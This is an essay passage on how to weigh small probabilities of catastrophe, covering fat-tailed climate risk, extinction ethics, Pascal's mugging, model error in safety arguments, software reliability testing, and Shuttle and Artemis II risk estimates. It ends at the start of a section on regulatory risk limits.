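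In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that for some hazards the calculation of expected loss never converges to a finite value. He calls a tail "fat" if the probability of an outcome falls more slowly than exponentially as the outcome becomes more extreme. He drew on 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and added an allowance for methane and other gases that warming might release. By his estimates, which he called extremely crude, doubling greenhouse gases has about a 5 per cent chance of eventually warming the planet by more than 10°C, and about a 1 per cent chance of warming it by more than 20°C.

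His general result, known as the dismal theorem, concerns consumption *C* about two centuries from now, with today's consumption set to 1. Let *Y* = ln *C*, so that a collapse in consumption makes *Y* very negative. An extra unit of consumption then is worth *βe*^(−*γY*) of today's, where *β* discounts for time. It is worth an enormous amount to people who have almost nothing. The most that people today should give up for one guaranteed extra unit in the future is the average of this value over all possible outcomes:

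$$E[M]=\beta\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\gamma y}f(y)\,dy$$

If *f* is a normal distribution with a known spread, very bad outcomes become rare faster than they become worse, and the average is finite. But nobody knows the spread. People have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, *n*, together with whatever they knew before, whose strength Weitzman represents by *k*. Allowing for all the values the spread might have turns the normal distribution into one with a fatter tail, which shrinks only like |*y*| raised to the power −(*n* + *k*). The exponential *e*^(−*γy*) eventually outgrows any power, so for any finite amount of data

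$$E[M]=\infty$$

Taken literally, Weitzman's model implies that people today should give up everything they have for one guaranteed unit of consumption in two centuries. Weitzman did not recommend this. He thought the model needed a limit on how bad the worst outcome could be, something like the value of a statistical life but for civilisation as a whole. With that limit, the model's answer depends heavily on a very large number that nobody knows. So, other things being equal, the less people know about extreme outcomes, the more they should worry about them.

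William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that fat tails are not enough to produce this result. He supposed that the probability density of consumption close to zero is proportional to *c*ᵃ, where a small *a* means a fat tail. Expected marginal utility is then infinite only if

$$\gamma \geq 1+a$$

Both the tail and the risk aversion therefore have to be extreme. Nordhaus estimated *a* from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For falls of more than roughly 15 per cent, the estimate was about 4.2, which would require a γ above 5, well beyond what economists usually observe. For falls of more than 70 per cent, it was about 2.4, which would require a γ of about 3.4.

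Nordhaus also objected to the utility function. With γ above 1, utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero, which implies that society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were 10 to the power of minus one million. He thought it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. He also used ice-core records from Vostok in Antarctica to argue that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide could not warm the planet by more than about 12°C. He concluded that nobody had yet found a real case in which the tail outweighs everything else, though he thought the theorem was a useful reminder to look for one.

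The criticism of the infinite result is convincing, but the evidence about tails is weaker. The countries in Nordhaus's data collapsed while the rest of the world could still trade with them and send aid, and no historical record can include a collapse of the whole world. As Weitzman had already pointed out, an upper limit on warming doesn't settle how much damage 12°C would do. Anthoff and Tol (2021) tested the theorem on three climate models and found support in only one, at low discount rates, though their meta-analysis could not reject it. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind the approach than to its technicalities.

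If the possible loss has no upper limit, the break-even probability for acting is zero. If the loss has a limit, the break-even probability is above zero but may depend mostly on the worst few outcomes. Nordhaus adds that these extreme outcomes should influence a decision only if the decision can affect them. For example, if no available measure could stop the largest asteroids, their severity is no reason to choose one measure over another.

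### The loss of the future

The best-known argument that extinction is a special kind of loss comes at the end of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He held that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would believe the opposite. The survivors of the first war could eventually rebuild, and since civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, nearly all of human history might still lie ahead.

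If only people now alive count, killing 100 per cent of them instead of 99 adds about 80 million deaths to nearly 8 billion, which makes the loss 1 per cent larger. If future people count equally, and 100 million are born each year for another million years, extinction would prevent 100 trillion lives, about 12,500 times the present population. The break-even probability would fall by roughly the same factor. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord extends Parfit's comparison to anything that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, including a collapse with no recovery.

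The size of that future is uncertain. David Thorstad pointed out in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that people who think the risk of extinction is high should expect a short future unless the risk later falls. If humanity faced a one-in-six chance of extinction every century, which is Ord's estimate for the present one, it could expect to last only about five or six more centuries. Preventing one catastrophe would then save tens of billions of future lives instead of 100 trillion. Ord's argument depends on the danger being temporary, and he believes it can be.

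Others reject the idea that possible lives count in this way. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are neutral about creating happy people. On such a view, extinction is terrible for those who die and may end projects they care about, but it does not wrong people who never come to exist. Economists more commonly compromise by discounting the future. At 1 per cent a year, a million years of welfare count about as much as the next hundred years would without discounting.

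The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows how far the result can move when only existing people count. He assumes that superintelligent AI could reduce everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving people an average of 1,400 more years instead of 40. If *x* is the probability that launching it kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy when

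$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If AI would add only 20 years to each life, the limit is 33 per cent. Bostrom then allows for each extra year being worth less the more years a person has. Applying the mild curvature he takes from health economics to the two lifespans behind the 97 per cent figure lowers it only to about 93 per cent. He leaves a calculation that includes future generations for later work.

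Average life expectancy is a poor guide on its own, even for people who care only about the living. A launch that was certain to kill 96 per cent of humanity and gave the rest 1,400 years would raise the average from 40 years to 56, and almost nobody would think that acceptable. Jones's model has a related weakness, in that it treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, since each person faces the same risk either way. Jones acknowledges that many people see the two differently. One reason, Growiec and Prettner suggest, is that a population can recover from scattered deaths by having children but not from extinction.

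Caring more about the future can also favour taking more risk. When Jones discounts future welfare less, and AI brings unlimited wealth but does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if γ is 2. When AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because every future generation would enjoy the longer lives. But Jones is comparing adopting AI now with never adopting it. If people could get the same medical advances later and more safely, the gamble would only bring them sooner, and getting them a few decades sooner matters little compared with a future of a million years.

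The risk to people alive today is enough to justify substantial precautions. A 1 per cent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths among the present population, and Jones's 15.8 per cent budget counts only those people. When he adds an equal number of future people, the budget rises to 29.5 per cent.

### Whether the reasoning proves too much

If a large enough loss can justify a precaution at any probability, then anyone can make a case for a precaution by making the described loss larger. Bostrom illustrated this problem with a story about a promised gain in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), whose name Eliezer Yudkowsky had coined two years earlier. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger claims to have magic powers and promises a thousand quadrillion extra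 days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at one in ten quadrillion. The expected gain is therefore a hundred happy days, which is worth far more than the wallet, so Pascal hands the wallet over.

One reply is that larger promised rewards are less believable, and their probability may fall faster than the rewards grow. This helps against muggers, who can name any number they like, but it need not hold for every hazard. Another reply is to put an upper limit on utility, as Jones's model does whenever γ is above 1. But once an outcome is close to that limit, saving or losing billions more lives makes almost no difference to its utility.

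Bradley Monton defends a more direct solution in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), which is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Expected utility is a good guide to how things go on average over many repetitions, but a person has only one life. Someone who keeps paying for tiny chances of huge rewards will almost certainly end up worse off without ever winning one. Monton sets his own cut-off at about one in two quadrillion and allows that other people may reasonably choose a different one. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, roughly a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, which such men ignore.

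To be workable, a cut-off of this kind would have to apply to the total probability of a kind of harm over a whole course of action. Otherwise, an analyst could divide a 1 per cent risk into a thousand detailed scenarios, each with a probability of one in 100,000, and dismiss them all under Buffon's rule. Similarly, someone facing ten thousand independent risks of one in 10,000 might consider them one at a time and ignore every one, even though together they give a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster.

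Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that ignoring tiny probabilities has worse consequences than respecting them. A 99 per cent chance of saving a million lives seems better than saving one life for certain. A chance 1 per cent smaller than that seems better still if it would save vastly more lives. After about 3,400 such steps, the probability is below one in a quadrillion. If every step is an improvement, the final gamble is better than saving one life for certain. Anyone who disagrees has to say either that at some step a minute reduction in probability outweighs any increase in lives saved, or that a series of improvements need not add up to an improvement.

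Wilkinson adds that people who reject these gambles may have to let their choices depend on facts that seem irrelevant. Whether an action is better could depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt, because past lives count towards the total value that the action adds to. Wilkinson accepts that his own conclusion is hard to believe, but claims that the alternatives are harder. His argument shows at least that any cut-off has unwelcome implications. It doesn't help estimate a probability of one in a quadrillion, so it is much stronger as a point about consistency than as advice on how to spend money.

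The dispute matters for probabilities below the proposed cut-offs, which differ by a factor of about 200 billion. Buck's figure of three in a million for igniting the atmosphere is below Buffon's cut-off but far above Monton's. Kent's proposed limit for collider experiments, one in a quadrillion per year, is only twice Monton's cut-off. A 1 per cent risk is a hundred times Buffon's cut-off and 20 trillion times Monton's, and householders routinely insure against fires with a lower annual probability than 1 per cent.

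People can therefore act on a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe without first resolving Pascal's mugging. Whether to accept such a risk depends on the benefits and on how much people value their lives. On Jones's figures, the risk would be acceptable in exchange for growth of 10 per cent a year even if γ is 3, but on Growiec and Prettner's it would be unacceptable once γ reaches 1.5.

Even when the probability of catastrophe is not tiny, a single precaution may change it by only a tiny amount. A safety test that lowers it from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent reduces it by one in 10,000, and one engineer's work may change it by far less. But if a hundred teams could each take a precaution as effective as that test, and each dismisses it as negligible, the probability stays at 1 per cent.

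## When the estimate itself may be wrong

The break-even rule treats the probability of catastrophe as a single known number. In practice, people who assess a catastrophe usually have a best estimate, some doubt about the analysis behind it, and colleagues whose estimates differ. Doubt about the analysis can make the probability they should use a thousand times higher than their best estimate, even if that estimate is probably right.

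### Mean, median and percentile

Suppose an engineer is 90 per cent confident that a launch has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in disaster, but allows a 10 per cent chance that the figure is really one in a hundred. The median, which is the value in the middle of the engineer's range of belief, is one in a million. The mean weights each value by the engineer's confidence in it:

$$0.9\times 10^{-6}+0.1\times 10^{-2}\approx 10^{-3}$$

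The mean is about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the median. Almost all of the mean comes from the possibility the engineer considers unlikely.

For a single choice judged by expected loss, the mean is the only feature of the spread of probability estimates that matters. If the probability is *p*ᵢ with confidence *w*ᵢ, and the loss is *L*, the expected loss is the sum of *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ*L*, which equals *L* times the mean probability. If a fully effective precaution costs 10 and the disaster would cost 100,000, the break-even probability is one in 10,000. The engineer should take the precaution because the mean is ten times that threshold, even though the median is a hundredth of it.

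Some safety rules instead set a limit on a percentile, such as requiring 90 per cent confidence that the risk is below one in 100,000. The engineer's launch would pass, although its mean risk is a hundred times the limit, because the rule restricts how likely the risk is to exceed the limit but not by how much. The mean can also be far above a percentile such as the median when the uncertainty is spread smoothly over a range. Risk analysts often use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve. If its 95th percentile is ten times the median, the mean is 2.7 times the median, and if the 95th percentile is a hundred times the median, the mean is about 50 times.

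The mean can mislead when people repeat the choice. If a thousand launches all share the engineer's one unknown probability of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10 per cent, because disaster is nearly certain in the bad case and very unlikely in the good one. Treating each launch as an independent risk at the mean probability would give 63 per cent. Multiplying the mean probability by the mean loss also understates the expected loss if the flaw that makes a disaster more likely would make it worse too.

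### The chance that the argument is wrong

For very low estimates, the main doubt is usually model error, the possibility that the analysis itself is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to include it. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. If the catastrophe happens, the argument is either sound or unsound, so

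$$P(X)=P(X \text{ and } A)+P(X \text{ and not } A)$$

The probability that two things are both true equals the probability of the second multiplied by the probability of the first given the second. Applying this to each term gives

$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

A safety report gives only *P*(*X*|*A*), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument holds. Suppose that figure is one in a billion. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, the total probability, *P*(*X*), is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Even when *P*(*X*|*A*) is zero, as in Bethe's claim that atmospheric ignition was impossible, *P*(*X*) can still be above zero.

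A flaw rate of one in a thousand is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. That range is probably a lower bound on the rate of serious errors, because many never lead to a retraction. They also put the rate of wrong doses in hospitals at 1 to 2 per cent, even though the staff are doing simple arithmetic with lives at stake.

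An argument can fail in its calculations, its model or its underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb misjudged its yield in 1954 because their model left out reactions of lithium-7, although they understood nuclear physics well enough. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it from within. Rechecking his calculations would not have revealed the problem, so a review that covers only the calculations leaves much of the doubt in place.

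If a model is wrong, the true risk could be lower or higher than reported. But when the reported risk is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher, so allowing for model error raises the expected risk. When the reported risk is 10 per cent, the same allowance barely changes the estimate.

### The collider reports

The 1999 CERN bound on the American collider, two in a billion per year, came from an argument with about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a flaw somewhere, more than a million times the bound. By 2005 the collider had been running for five years on the basis of this argument. That year Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in it. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but nobody would be alive to observe the Earth if they had destroyed it,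 so its survival is weaker evidence than it looks. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument by considering when planets form, and got a lower bound of one in a trillion per year.

The next dispute was over whether the Large Hadron Collider at CERN could create a black hole that would consume the Earth. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with three arguments in 2008. Several theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not, it would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes that the Earth or Sun would have stopped, and both still exist. If it were both stable and neutral, either it would grow too slowly to matter or others like it would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument covers the case in which the previous one fails, so the three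 together are much stronger than any one alone.

Ord and colleagues asked when the remaining risk would be acceptable. They counted only the 6.5 billion people then alive and supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. The chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, must then be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it was too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument, and wanted more work done before anyone relied on the report alone.

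An obvious objection is that both of those terms are guesses, so the formula can produce almost any answer. Ord and colleagues concede that nobody knows what value to give the chance of disaster if the argument fails. They reply that using the report's number directly also involves a guess, because it sets the extra term to zero, the least plausible value. They also consider that their own method may be wrong. If there is a 90 per cent chance that it is wrong and the report's one in a billion should stand, the overall estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's.

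The reply shows that a tiny reported probability shouldn't be taken at face value, but it doesn't show that the collider was too dangerous. Finding a flaw in a safety argument returns people to roughly what they should have believed without the argument. For a black hole to destroy the Earth, the collider would have to make one, it would have to last, and it would have to grow quickly. Someone who gave each step a one-in-100 chance, assuming the earlier steps had happened, would start with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, far below 0.15 per cent. Those figures are guesses too, but physicists can debate them one at a time.

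When an argument for safety may be flawed, getting a smaller risk estimate from the same argument adds little reassurance. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If there is a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and disaster follows, lowering the chance of disaster with a sound argument from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁴⁰ reduces the total risk by only about 0.1%. A second argument that shares none of the first one's assumptions would help much more.

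### What tests without failures can show

Testing might seem to avoid the problem, since it measures failures directly. But a test with no failures only limits how high the failure rate can be. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* trials in a row without failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that would still produce such a run at least 5 per cent of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

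After n trials without failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,000 trials, the bound is about 0.3 per cent. Someone who began by thinking every failure rate equally likely would then have a mean estimate of about 0.1 per cent. Lowering the upper bound to one in a million would take about three million trials, all without failure.

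In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that if a program has run for some period without failing, and the assessor has little other evidence, it has only about an even chance of running for the same period again without failing. Even odds of a billion hours without failure would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would cut this to about 114 years.

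Ricky Butler and George Finelli reached the same limit that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and argued that redundancy does not remove it. If three separately written programs each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, all three would fail at once in one of every billion uses. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, and it would take about as much testing to show that the programs fail independently as to test the whole system.

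Other evidence, such as a design simple enough to check line by line, can reduce the testing needed. But few assessors could honestly express that evidence as a complete set of prior probabilities. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two beliefs from them, and then finds the least favourable set of probabilities consistent with those beliefs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives the example of a nuclear reactor's protection system. An assessor is 70 per cent confident that the system has no faults, and wants to know whether it fails in fewer than one in 10,000 of the emergencies in which it is needed.

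The least favourable assumption is that, if the system does have faults, its failure rate is only just above the limit, because tests are then least likely to reveal it. Let *θ* be the initial confidence that the system is free of faults and *b* the limit. If the tests are independent, the confidence that the system meets the limit after *n* tests without failure is at least

$$\frac{\theta}{\theta+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

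With *θ* at 0.7 and *b* at one in 10,000, reaching 95 per cent confidence takes about 21,000 tests, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three. The assessor's prior belief therefore replaces about 9,000 tests, and the result is only as reliable as that belief. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the approach to find the worst-case chance that software will run without failure in future.

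All these calculations assume that the tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that this assumption can make the results far too optimistic. A system that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing 1,000 independent tests. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that the tests all exercise the same situation, and so amount to one test, its chance of passing them all rises to about 10 per cent. A safe system is then only about ten times as likely as this one to produce a perfect record, and running more tests of the same kind would barely raise that ratio.

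*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* finds that conservative confidence in a system eventually falls as successful tests accumulate, unless the assessor thinks the system may be free of faults. A very long run of successes starts to look more like evidence that the tests are repeating themselves than evidence that the system is reliable.

### Estimates of the risk of losing a Space Shuttle

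The Space Shuttle is one of the few cases in which people could check estimates of disaster risk made beforehand against a long record. When it first flew in 1981, NASA assured the public that it was as safe as a Boeing 747, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. In January 1986, *Challenger* broke apart on the programme's 25th flight, killing its crew of seven.

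The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), he wrote that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. Feynman compared this with the record of solid-fuel rockets, which had failed in 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. He thought special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

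An outsider who couldn't tell which group was right and weighted their estimates equally should have used the mean, about 1 in 200. That is half the engineers' figure and 500 times the managers' figure. The geometric mean, about 1 in 3,000, would have been much too low for a decision based on expected loss.

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's final risk model and thirty years of flights to reconstruct the risk at earlier dates. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives the reconstructed figure for the first flight as 1 in 12. A news report copied on collectSPACE gives slightly higher figures from NASA's assessment, of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen. On those figures, the chance of completing the 24 flights before *Challenger*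 without a loss was only about 7 per cent, so either NASA had been lucky or the reconstruction is somewhat too high. But the 24 safe flights were not strong evidence of safety, since the upper bound on the risk per flight from a run of that length is about 12 per cent.

NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 67. With so few losses, the record is compatible with an average risk anywhere from about 0.2 to 5 per cent per flight. If the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. If the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 had been right, it would have been about 39 per cent. The record therefore rules out the managers' figure for practical purposes and is consistent with the engineers' figure as an average. We can't tell from it how dangerous the early flights were, because the vehicle kept changing.

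A more thorough analysis at the time would still have given too low a figure. To estimate what one could have found, Benjamin and colleagues removed from the final model what NASA had learned from its two accidents. The full model put the risk at about five times the reduced model's figure just before the *Challenger* flight, and about three times before the 87th flight. Hamlin found that the risk changed little over the first 25 flights and then fell in steps, mostly after accidents had shown where it lay. The estimated risk also rose by about 80 per cent when NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the fuel tank, because more debris then struck the Shuttle.

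### The Artemis II heat shield

NASA faced a similar problem before Artemis II, which carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. The Orion capsule returned safely from the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, but its heat shield had lost chunks of protective material in more than 100 places, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024). The Artemis II capsule already had a shield of the same design. Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry* reports that replacing it would have delayed the flight by 18 months or more.

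After nearly two years of tests, engineers concluded that gas had built up inside the shield. The capsule had dipped into the atmosphere, risen out of it and descended again. While it was out, the surface cooled and became less permeable, but the hot material underneath kept producing gas. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* adds that the more permeable parts of the shield did not have the same damage, which supports this explanation. NASA kept the shield and chose a steeper return. *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?* (Berger, 2026) reports that this shortened the period of heating from 14 minutes to 8.

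NASA published no estimate of the chance that the heat shield would fail. Before Artemis I it had put the chance of losing Orion at 1 in 125, according to KRDO, but in March 2026 it declined to give a figure for the crewed Artemis II flight. *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* reports the reasons given by John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team: there was little data, and he wasn't sure what such numbers meant. In NASA's models, small meteoroids and orbital debris were the greatest danger to crews, yet both Shuttle disasters had begun during launch. Honeycutt would say only that the chance of the mission as a whole falling short was probably between 1 in 50 and 1 in 2.

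Outside experts did estimate the risk from the heat shield. In Chang's *Coming home may be the most dangerous part of Moon mission*, the former astronaut and heat-shield specialist Charles Camarda's hunch was that the crew had a 95 per cent chance of returning safely, or a 1-in-20 chance of disaster. In Scientific American's *NASA's Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*, the materials engineer Ed Pope put the risk of shield failure between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50. Neither man derived his figure from a model. Camarda's main complaint was that nobody could identify the worst case without a model of how cracks grow, and no such model existed.

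Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, who reviewed the work for NASA, agreed that no such model existed and thought one almost impossible to build. He was reassured because the simulations used pessimistic assumptions instead. In the simulations, whenever part of a block became hot enough, it cracked and a whole layer came off, exposing the next layer to faster heating. Enough of the shield still survived in every variation of the return that the engineers tried.

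NASA's engineers also ran "what if we're wrong" tests. They assumed that large pieces of the shield had come off completely, so they exposed the structure underneath to intense heat for between 10 seconds and 10 minutes. Berger reports that the structure stayed solid, and that the engineers expected the crew to survive and the capsule to land watertight. In the formula of Ord and colleagues, the research into trapped gas reduced the chance that the safety argument was flawed, while these tests reduced the chance of disaster if it was. If, for illustration, the first chance was 1 in 5 and the second 1 in 50, the possibility of a flawed argument would add 1 in 250 to the risk. Camarda still objected to flying with a known defect and relying on a workaround.

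The astronauts landed safely on 10 April. Lausson (2026), in *À 2 200 °C au retour, le bouclier d'Orion séparait les astronautes*, reports that NASA's detailed count found nine damaged areas, compared with 103 on Artemis I, and NASA (2026) concluded that the shield had performed as expected. The safe landing alone is weak evidence about the risk. Someone who had thought risks of 1 in 5 and 1 in 1,000 equally likely before the flight should still give the higher risk a probability of about 44 per cent afterwards. The fall in damage is better evidence because it supports the engineers' explanation of the cracking, which had predicted it. However, one flight cannot show how often cracks might spread in the way Camarda feared.

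### Picking the lowest estimate

When people choose the option with the best estimate, it turns out worse than estimated on average, even if every analyst is unbiased. This happens because the best estimate is more likely than the others to contain a favourable error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), by James Smith and Robert Winkler, named this problem.

Suppose a company considers ten designs that each carry a true risk of one in 1,000, and its estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 35 times too low on average (using the geometric mean), or around one in 35,000. The company will similarly underestimate the risk if it commissions several safety studies and relies on the most reassuring one.

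Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected before seeing it, and to move it further if the estimate is less reliable. On a logarithmic scale, with *τ* for the true spread among designs and *σ* for the typical error,

$$\text{adjusted}=\text{prior}+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\text{estimate}-\text{prior})$$

If designs of this kind centre on a risk of one in 1,000 and typically differ by a factor of about three, while the estimates are wrong by a factor of ten, the fraction is one fifth. An estimate of one in 100,000 then becomes about one in 2,500, which is the median of the adjusted distribution. The mean is higher, at about one in 1,500. The correction depends on a sensible prior, which is hardest to find for a technology with no close relatives.

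A similar bias arises when several people can each act alone. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose five laboratories could each release something that is in fact too dangerous to release, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging it as safe. The chance that at least one proceeds is

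$$1-0.9^5\approx 41\%$$

The most optimistic of the five laboratories determines whether the release happens, even if all five are careful and mean well. To bring the combined chance of a mistaken release back to 10 per cent, each laboratory would have to reduce its own chance of error to about 2 per cent. If they decided by majority vote instead, the combined chance would be under 1 per cent, because at least three laboratories would have to make the same mistake.

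These figures assume that the five make their errors independently. If they all use the same faulty test, they will tend to be wrong together, so the chance of release is closer to 10 per cent and a vote helps much less. The bias reverses if any one of them can block the others. If each has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking something safe for something dangerous, the chance that at least one vetoes a harmless release is also 41 per cent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg therefore favour deferring to the group's judgement in such cases, which can mean either going ahead or holding back.

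### How large a safety margin should be

A safety margin is a deliberate gap between the level at which one acts and the level thought to be dangerous. It protects against errors in the dangerous direction. Suppose a part fails at a known temperature, and an operator has to decide how close to that temperature a reading can come before shutting down. The operator should shut down once the chance that the true temperature has passed the limit reaches the break-even probability *p*\*. If errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, and nothing else is known about the temperature, the margin is

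$$\text{margin}=z\,\sigma$$

where *z* is the number of standard deviations that an error exceeds with probability *p*\*. When *p*\* is 50 per cent, the margin is zero. The table gives the margin for lower thresholds, first for a bell curve and then for a fatter-tailed distribution with the same standard deviation (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom).

| Break-even probability | Bell curve | Fatter tail |
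|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3*σ* | 2.6*σ* |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.1*σ* | 5.9*σ* |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.8*σ* | 60*σ* |

When the stakes are catastrophic, the choice of error distribution matters more than any other factor, though it hardly matters when they are moderate. The right choice depends on how often very large errors occur, which we cannot learn from small samples.

A safety margin must also allow for change between checks. If the dangerous quantity grows by 10 per cent a month, and measuring it and responding takes three months, the operator has to act at about 75 per cent of the danger level to avoid passing it, and at a lower level still to allow for error in the estimate.

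Past failures are a rough guide to how far a risk estimate may be off. Cross and Vesely note in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new rockets fail much more often than risk models predict, because the models usually describe a mature vehicle. Benjamin and colleagues compared early failures with known risks in several programmes and suggested how far the real risk of a new system is likely to exceed the calculated risk.

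| Circumstances | Likely real risk, as a multiple of the calculated risk |
|---|---|
| At least 125 flights of the same system, with the risk no longer falling | 1 |
| Familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ranked first | 2 |
| New technology and significant time pressure, but safety ranked first | 3 |
| New technology and significant time pressure, with cost or schedule ranked equal to safety | 5 |
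| Extreme time pressure, with cost or schedule ranked well above safety | up to 10 |

If the limit is 1 in 1,000 and the multiple is five, the calculated risk should be no more than 1 in 5,000. The record of nuclear power gives some support for multiples of this size. A 1975 American study predicted one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation, and the world had three in about the first 15,000, roughly four times the predicted rate. But the evidence comes from a handful of programmes, mostly rockets, and it is easy to be too generous when judging which row applies.

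The multiples also come from systems whose calculated risks were far above one in a million, and they would be misleading for much smaller risks. Multiplying one in a billion by five gives only one in 200 million, but the chance of a flaw in the analysis can keep the real risk near one in a million. In that case, the useful measures are an independent argument or a second line of protection, such as the structure beneath Orion's heat shield.

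A margin can count the same caution twice, as can the exaggerated assumptions in LA-602. If the estimate is already a mean that allows for model error and selection, adding a further margin requires a separate reason, such as delay in responding.

Damage that stays within a safety margin does not prove that a design is safe if the designers did not expect the damage. Before the *Challenger* accident, hot gas had eroded some of the rubber seals in the Shuttle's boosters by a third of their radius, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the designers never meant the beam to crack. On Artemis I, the heat shield was damaged, but the structure behind it reached 160°F, well below its limit of 500°F. The engineers still treated the damage as serious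 because their models had not predicted it.

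## Fixed limits set by regulators

Even with a sound estimate and a sensible margin, someone still has to weigh risk against benefits in each case. Many regulators restrict that weighing with a tolerability limit, a fixed level of risk above which they ordinarily do not allow an activity, whatever its benefits. The best-known limits come from nuclear power and aviation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have begun adapting both industries' methods to AI.

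### Why regulators fix a limit in advance

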